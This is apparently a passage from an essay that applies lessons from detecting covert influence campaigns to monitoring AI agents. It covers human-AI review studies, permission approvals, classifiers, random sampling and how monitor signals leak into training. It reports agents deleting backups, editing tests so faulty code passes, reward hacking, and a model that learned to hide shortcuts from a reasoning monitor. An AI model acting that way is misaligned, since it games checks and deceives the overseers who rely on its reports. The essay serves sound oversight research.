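Analysts seem to measure their own reliability much less often than they look for more evidence. One reason may be that they often deliver a report to a separate client or agency, which then decides what to do. Stampe and Grimme found tension when analysts were asked to evaluate the effects of decisions they had supported, because some did not see that as their job. If the client never reports back, the analyst has no outcome to compare with the original flag.

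## What carries over to the oversight of AI agents

Companies that run AI agents, like platforms that look for coordinated campaigns, have more activity to check than people can read. An agent can take hundreds of steps in an afternoon, and there may be thousands of agents. Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions of Claude Code, its coding agent, that took place between October 2025 and April 2026. Reading them at ten minutes each would take one person more than 30 years of full-time work. Developers therefore use software to flag some of the activity for people to review.

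OpenAI divides the work this way when it monitors the coding agents its own staff use. According to *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026), a monitor built on GPT-5.4 Thinking reads each session after it ends, including the agent's written reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. In about five months it reviewed tens of millions of runs and raised roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, many of them caused by staff deliberately testing the system. That is about seven alerts a day, few enough for a small team to read properly. No alert reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for things like coherent scheming, according to AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks*.

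Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose output is too large or too difficult for people to check unaided. Much of it, like the work on detecting coordinated campaigns, is about which cases people should judge and what they should see when they do.

### What a developer already knows

The five judgments about a campaign all have counterparts for agents, but the evidence is different.

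| Judgment | Covert campaign | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Do they act together? | Analysts infer it from timing and content | Logs show which runs share a model, a user or a task |
| Is there deception? | Analysts compare a persona with outside evidence | Reviewers compare the agent's report with the log of what it did |
| Who is behind it? | Often only a country | The developer knows the account and the model, but may not know what caused the behavior |
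| Does it matter? | Depends on audience and effect | Depends on what the agent changed and whether anyone can undo it |
| What should be done? | Remove, warn, publish or keep watching | Block, undo, or change the model or its permissions |

Developers have the biggest advantage on the third question. OpenAI could not name a sponsor for "Dark Clark", but a company always knows whose account started an agent on its own service. It may still have to find out whether a harmful action came from the user's instructions, from text the agent read on a web page, or from behavior the model learned in training.

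A developer can often find out why an AI agent did something by running it again. If an agent deletes a backup, the developer can restore the files and repeat the task 100 times. If the agent deletes the backup in 30 of those runs, the first deletion wasn't a fluke. If the developer then removes one web page from the material the agent reads and the deletions stop, the page was probably the cause. Analysts studying a coordinated campaign can't run this kind of test, because they can't repeat an election without the troll farm. Rerunning an agent is less reliable when the task involved other people or live websites, which the developer can't restore, or when the model behaves differently because it recognizes a test.

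### Dividing fact-checks between people and an AI

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, reports the most detailed experiment on sharing this kind of work. People and an AI system judged whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and the researchers compared their answers with labels from high-quality human raters.

The AI system split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a rating. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common rating as its answer. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that gave that answer, so 31 out of 50 would mean a confidence of 0.62. People rated the sentences for which the AI's confidence was 0.62 or lower, and the researchers kept the AI's answer for the rest.

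| Who rated the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people voting on low-confidence sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with people also seeing the AI's search results and evidence | 91.3% |

The low-confidence group was 280 sentences, 15% of the total. The AI was right on only 60.5% of them, while the people's majority vote was right on 71.3%. The AI was right on about 92% of the other sentences, so using the people's vote there would have made the results worse.

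Sending the 280 sentences to people avoided about 30 mistakes. Each sentence had five or six ratings, and people completed about 25 ratings an hour, so the ratings took roughly 60 hours, or two hours per mistake avoided. Two hours would be little time to spend avoiding a mistake when overseeing an agent with access to a company's production database, but a lot for an agent that drafts meeting notes.

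Jain and colleagues then tested nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences, each with a separate group of about 72 people. Some groups saw only search results, with or without selected quotations. Others also saw the AI's reasoning, its judgment or its confidence. One group saw two opposing arguments, as in a debate.

Only the search results with quotations significantly improved overall accuracy, from about 69% to 73%. When the AI's own judgment was correct, they raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, the increase from 61.5% to 64.0% was not significant.

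People who saw the evidence, the reasoning and the judgment did even better when the AI was correct, at 86%, but significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong. Showing the judgment with only a confidence score also caused over-reliance. The debate didn't cause over-reliance, but it didn't help either, possibly because people ignored such a long text.

A person reviewing an AI agent's work could do the same, reading the agent's commands and the files they changed before seeing the monitor's verdict. The AI in this experiment helped find evidence even on sentences where its conclusions were poor.

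The 91.3% figure calls for some caution because people who had taken part before could join the round that produced it. In a later round, practiced raters working without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% at the start, and combining their votes with the AI's ratings gave 90.3%. Seeing the evidence no longer helped them significantly, and seeing the full output, with the AI's judgment and confidence, made them less accurate. Practice may therefore explain part of the earlier gain. Jain and colleagues also chose the 0.62 cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, which tends to inflate accuracy.

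### Harder tasks and smaller gains

Two follow-up studies, both led by Jain, found much less benefit. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) used questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered 68.9% of them correctly, and combining its answers with human ones raised accuracy to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence poorly predicted which ones.

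The researchers also had the model split questions into subtasks and pass the ones it was unsure about to people. This helped with some factual questions but not with detecting deception. The subtasks tended to cover what a conversation was about, but the raters needed to judge whether the AI in it was acting deceptively.

In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) studied tasks closer to overseeing agents. Their 3,957 items included plans that an agent might carry out and conversations in which a model might be lying. Groups of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and a Claude Sonnet model on 65.3%. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have reached 78.0%. But even the best rules the researchers tested for each combination of data and settings were, on average, 0.3 percentage points less accurate than using only the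 better of the two sources.

Help from a model again made people worse at correcting it. On items that Sonnet got wrong, unaided people were right 36.7% of the time, compared with 20.6% for people who saw three candidate answers. In a test of whether models were lying, when the model ranked a wrong answer first and the right one lower on the list, people chose the right answer only 11% of the time, although they couldn't see the ranking. On detailed unsafe plans, unaided people were right 89.7% of the time, compared with 81.2% for people given one kind of help and 84.9% for people given another.

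The researchers made these tasks difficult by excluding ones that models already did well. The raters were paid online workers, who may miss things that an engineer would notice in their own company's systems. Even so, the results make it hard to assume that adding a person to a monitor will improve it. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI's confidence could be used to find a group of cases where people did better than the AI, and a developer would have to show that the same is true of its own monitor.

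### Approving every step

Until recently, coding agents usually asked for the user's approval before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. A perfect reviewer would do the same if 97% of the requested actions were safe, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, although people often reject a plan because they want something different, not because it is dangerous.

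A controlled test gives stronger evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after they had seen at least 50 requests. Anthropic's classifier, which checks each action before it happens, blocked 89% of the same commands.

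The testers also added very little to the classifier, catching six of the 116 commands it missed (about 5%). They caught nearly 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, so the ones it missed seem to have been harder for people too.

Anthropic was testing its own product before making it the default, and the testers' own files weren't at risk. The test also doesn't show how many safe commands the classifier would have blocked. Still, research on automation bias would predict the decline over a session, and more careful testers would have to do several times better than these did to match the classifier.

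Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, which uses the classifier. This comparison is weaker because users had chosen their mode and a model graded the harm. If the safety systems flagged auto mode sessions more readily for minor problems, the percentage with serious harm would be lower even if auto mode were no safer.

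Many users had already stopped approving each step an agent takes. Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent use found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder. Users with around 750 sessions of experience did so more than 40% of the time, and they interrupted the agent in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users, Blockchain News reports.

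Experienced users may have moved from checking each step to watching for trouble. But people who approve every step also have less need to interrupt, because they can simply refuse a step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that some people may just be changing a default setting to suit themselves. People who reach 750 sessions are also unlikely to be typical of those who start. The figures don't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent damage.

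Timing matters more for agents than for most campaigns. Facebook's security director advised investigators to keep watching a campaign while they were still learning from it, but an agent can delete a database in seconds. A monitor that reads finished sessions can reveal a problem and help people repair it, but it can't stop the first instance. Preventing actions that nobody can undo therefore requires either blocking them automatically or making the agent wait for a person. OpenAI plans to shorten the delay in its monitoring and eventually block actions before they happen, according to AI News. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

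### Count false flags before adding reviewers

A request for permission is in effect a flag, and if an agent asks about every command, nearly all of its flags are false. Suppose agents run 100,000 commands, of which 100 are dangerous. A reviewer who catches 13.6% of the dangerous commands stops about 14. Adding a second reviewer with the same catch rate would double the cost of review and raise the total to about 25, if the two make mistakes independently.

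Suppose a classifier catches 89 of the dangerous commands and wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. A person would have to review 1,088 flags, of which 8% would be correct. If engineers cut the false-flag rate to 0.1%, the person would review only 189 flags, and 47% would be correct. This reduction would save more work than any plausible number of new reviewers could do, and reviewers would be much more likely to pay attention to the remaining flags.

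This lesson carries over well, but developers can tolerate more automatic mistakes than platforms can. Wrongly blocking a command usually delays the agent by a few minutes while it finds another way, whereas wrongly removing an activist group can silence it. Deferral rules for agents can therefore let software block actions on weaker evidence. In auto mode, Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, so a person sees the cases where the agent is stuck.

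A short queue can be misleading, though, because a monitor that overlooked most problems would also have one. OpenAI's 1,000 alerts from tens of millions of runs mean that at most about one run in 10,000 produced a false flag of that severity. That is an excellent rate, but it doesn't measure how many problems the monitor missed.

### Review groups of runs as well as single actions

Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. Anthropic's Clio, a system that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues described in 2024, uses a model to extract the topic and other features of each conversation. It then groups similar conversations and has a model write a title and summary for each group, so analysts can look for patterns without reading everyone's chats. In one case it helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts producing text to manipulate search engines, even though no single conversation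 had looked suspicious.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarization to detect both political influence campaigns and the misuse of agents that operate a computer. Thousands of sessions that consist mostly of clicks on advertisements suggest a click farm, even though a single click is harmless.

Searching for similar behavior doesn't transfer directly to AI agents. Copies of one model behave similarly by design, so a coordination detector would flag almost all of them. A better baseline is how an earlier version of the model, or a different model, behaves on the same tasks.

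Suppose an agent sometimes edits a test so that faulty code passes. A single case looks like a slip. If the old version of the agent did this in 0.5% of runs and the new one does it in 2%, the expected numbers in 200 runs are one and four, a difference that could easily be chance. In 5,000 runs they are 25 and 100, and the change is obvious. Reviewers who handled each case separately might dismiss all 100 as slips.

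Copies of a model share faults, so one confirmed case is a reason to search the logs of every run by that model. A fault that appears in 2% of runs will affect many customers, but the developer can correct it for all of them at once. Meta, by contrast, has to find a covert network's remaining accounts before it can remove them.

### Sample what nobody flagged

OpenAI's monitor consistently did better than the company's employees at reporting problems, according to AI News. This comparison is useful, much like checking a campaign detector against networks that journalists have exposed, but it doesn't reveal problems that both the employees and the monitor missed.

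Random samples of unflagged runs can reveal faults that the AI flagger misses, but they provide as little information about an agent's rare failures as they do about rare campaign accounts. They work much better for common faults. If agents took an improper shortcut in 2% of unflagged runs, a random sample of 3,000 of those runs would contain about 60 examples.

Developers can also create cases in which they know what misbehavior to look for. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic wrote that its checks before release had given no warning of misalignment as severe as it later found. It has since added tests that target the behavior directly, including a misconfigured security exercise with no solution within the permitted scope. An agent that "solves" the exercise must have broken the rules. Such tests are easier to build than a realistic covert campaign, but they cover only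 the kinds of behavior that somebody has already thought of.

Having a second model read the sample would be much cheaper than paying people, but it might miss the same things as the first. Shi and colleagues measured how far mistakes overlapped, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical mistakes. Two models from different companies scored 0.60, while people and models scored 0.41. A monitor built on the same model as the agent could plausibly share even more of its mistakes, though the experiment didn't test that. Human reviewers may therefore be most useful if they read a small part of the sample without seeing any model's verdict. Most of that sample should come from runs in which the agent could have done serious damage.

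### Keep the detector's signal out of training

Operators of covert campaigns learn from removals how to avoid detection, and Doppelganger's shift to smaller networks may be an example. Training can similarly teach a model to avoid detection, even if no one intends it.

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes an example. In one training run, a penalty for "reward hacks" (shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Reasoning that openly discussed a reward hack earned a lower score, so training made such reasoning rarer.

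The measurements come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over training, language about shortcuts fell by 61%, while solution features associated with shortcuts rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

If the 26% rise reflects actual shortcuts, a model that took 100 shortcuts at the start would take 126 at the end. The number it mentioned in its reasoning would fall from about 89 to 80, and the number it left unmentioned would rise from 11 to 46. Someone who monitored only the reasoning would count fewer shortcuts and conclude that the model had improved slightly. Google could tell that it hadn't because it also examined the solutions.

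This was one small run and not part of the training of a released model. But in a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change.

Of the four lessons, this one applies more fully to agents than to campaigns. When a platform removes a network, the operators learn that something gave them away. A developer, however, decides what training rewards, so it can leave the model's reasoning alone and fix the task that rewarded the shortcut. Anthropic reports renewed efforts to fix or remove training tasks that encourage misaligned behavior. Keeping the monitor separate from training is harder than it sounds, because a developer who trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest alerts is also selecting for behavior the monitor fails to detect.

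OpenAI's monitor reads its agents' reasoning as well as their actions, so training on its flags could teach the agents to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. There could then be fewer alerts, and the people reviewing them would have little reason to suspect a problem. Keeping the flags out of training avoids this risk but gives up an easy source of training data.
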